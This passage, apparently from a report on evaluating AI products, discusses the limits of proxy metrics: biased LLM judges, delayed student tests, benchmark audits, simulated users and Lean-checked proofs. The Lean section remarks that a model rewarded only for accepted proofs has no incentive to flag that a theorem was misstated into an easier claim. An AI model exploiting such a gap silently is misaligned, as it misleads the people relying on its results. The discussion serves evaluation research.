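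This takes days, so it can keep pace with new models, but a small sample can miss errors that matter. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version is actually 2 points better, but the judge marks only 87% of its good answers as good, compared with 90% of the old version's. The new version then appears 0.25 points worse, and scoring more answers only makes the company more confident in the wrong result. Reliably detecting the difference between 87% and 90% would take roughly 1,800 good answers from each version, all identified by experts. The experts' approval is also a proxy for what happens to users.

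The case for delayed and unassisted tests is the strongest, because the harm in the Turkish schools showed up only when students worked without the chatbot. Mondal and Bhardwaj want companies that sell educational AI to report whether students can still do the work without it after weeks or months. Such tests are also the slowest, and their results may not apply to newer models.

A company can avoid part of this problem by randomizing who gets access to the product and updating the model as usual. The trial then measures the effect of having the product for a year, which is what a school wants to know, but it can't show which update helped. The company can also reserve long trials for a few important changes and use the results to check the quick measures. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among the experts that even a few such trials are worth running, and conclude that nothing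 can replace them.

Developers can limit how far they push a proxy by stopping training early or giving the proxy a small weight. Either takes almost no time, and a small weight limited the damage when Meta trained on heart emojis. It is hard to know where to set the limit, and a limit that is too strict gives up real improvements. Past trials offer a rough guide. The six changes to the tutor raised preference by 1 to 6 points, so they don't show whether a change that raises it by 20 would improve the intended outcome. The company should test such a change more carefully.

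How far to rely on a proxy can also depend on how well the experiment measures the outcome itself. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes a formula that gives the proxy less weight as an experiment becomes large enough to measure the outcome directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers compared a new proxy with the existing one on 123 past tests before the company adopted the new one. This took little extra work because Netflix already had the tests, but a young AI company doesn't have them.

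In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the makers did about leaked answers, and how models score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a private coding test and disclosed nothing about how it had vetted the tasks.

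Audits find faults, as OpenAI's two reviews showed, but nobody has tested whether buyers choose better tools when they can read the audit results. Audits also require skilled engineers, and they can be out of date within months if new models have been trained on the tasks. Even a flawless benchmark may measure something buyers don't need.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a four-stage process. Evaluators first list everyone the system affects and what each group wants. They then choose measures of the abilities those goals require, and write down how the AI might change those abilities over time. Finally, they measure the abilities of each group separately, with and without the AI. In an invented example of a company with 5,000 engineers, the coding assistant scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. Averaging these scores would hide the differences between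 groups.

Each stage addresses a real weakness, but nobody has shown that the whole process leads to better decisions. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the objection about cost by comparing the cost of evaluation with that of the harm it could prevent. To save time, they would also use simulated users to predict in days what would otherwise take months to observe. They accept that the simulations must first match data from real deployments, so the company still has to run the slow study the first time. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) sets out when such simulated results can stand in for human ones, and finds long-term outcomes especially difficult. The simulated patients in the British medical study did far better than real people, which is a reason for caution.

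### When the check is the goal

In mathematics, a proxy can match its target exactly. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. If the goal is a valid proof of that theorem, a developer can train a model on whether Lean accepts its proofs, or let it make a million attempts and keep any that pass. Unless the checker has a bug, an invalid proof can't pass through luck or persuasive writing. This case matches the top row of the table for the tutoring company's 100 prompts, where the error is zero and more selection brings more of what the company wants.

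Suppose a model writes a Lean proof that an encryption method is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. Once Lean has checked the proof, people can accept the result without trusting the model or liking its style.

Lean checks the theorem as someone wrote it, which may not be the theorem they meant. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can become a different claim, possibly one that is much easier to prove. Rewarding a model for finished proofs gives it no incentive to point this out. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof.

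Even a correctly stated theorem can fail to settle the practical question. In the encryption example, the proof would not show that the underlying problem is hard, so the method could fail if someone found a fast way to solve it. The proof also would not cover the software in use, which might contain a bug or reveal the secret key through the time it takes to run. Cryptographers and engineers would have to examine the hardness of the problem and the security of the software separately.
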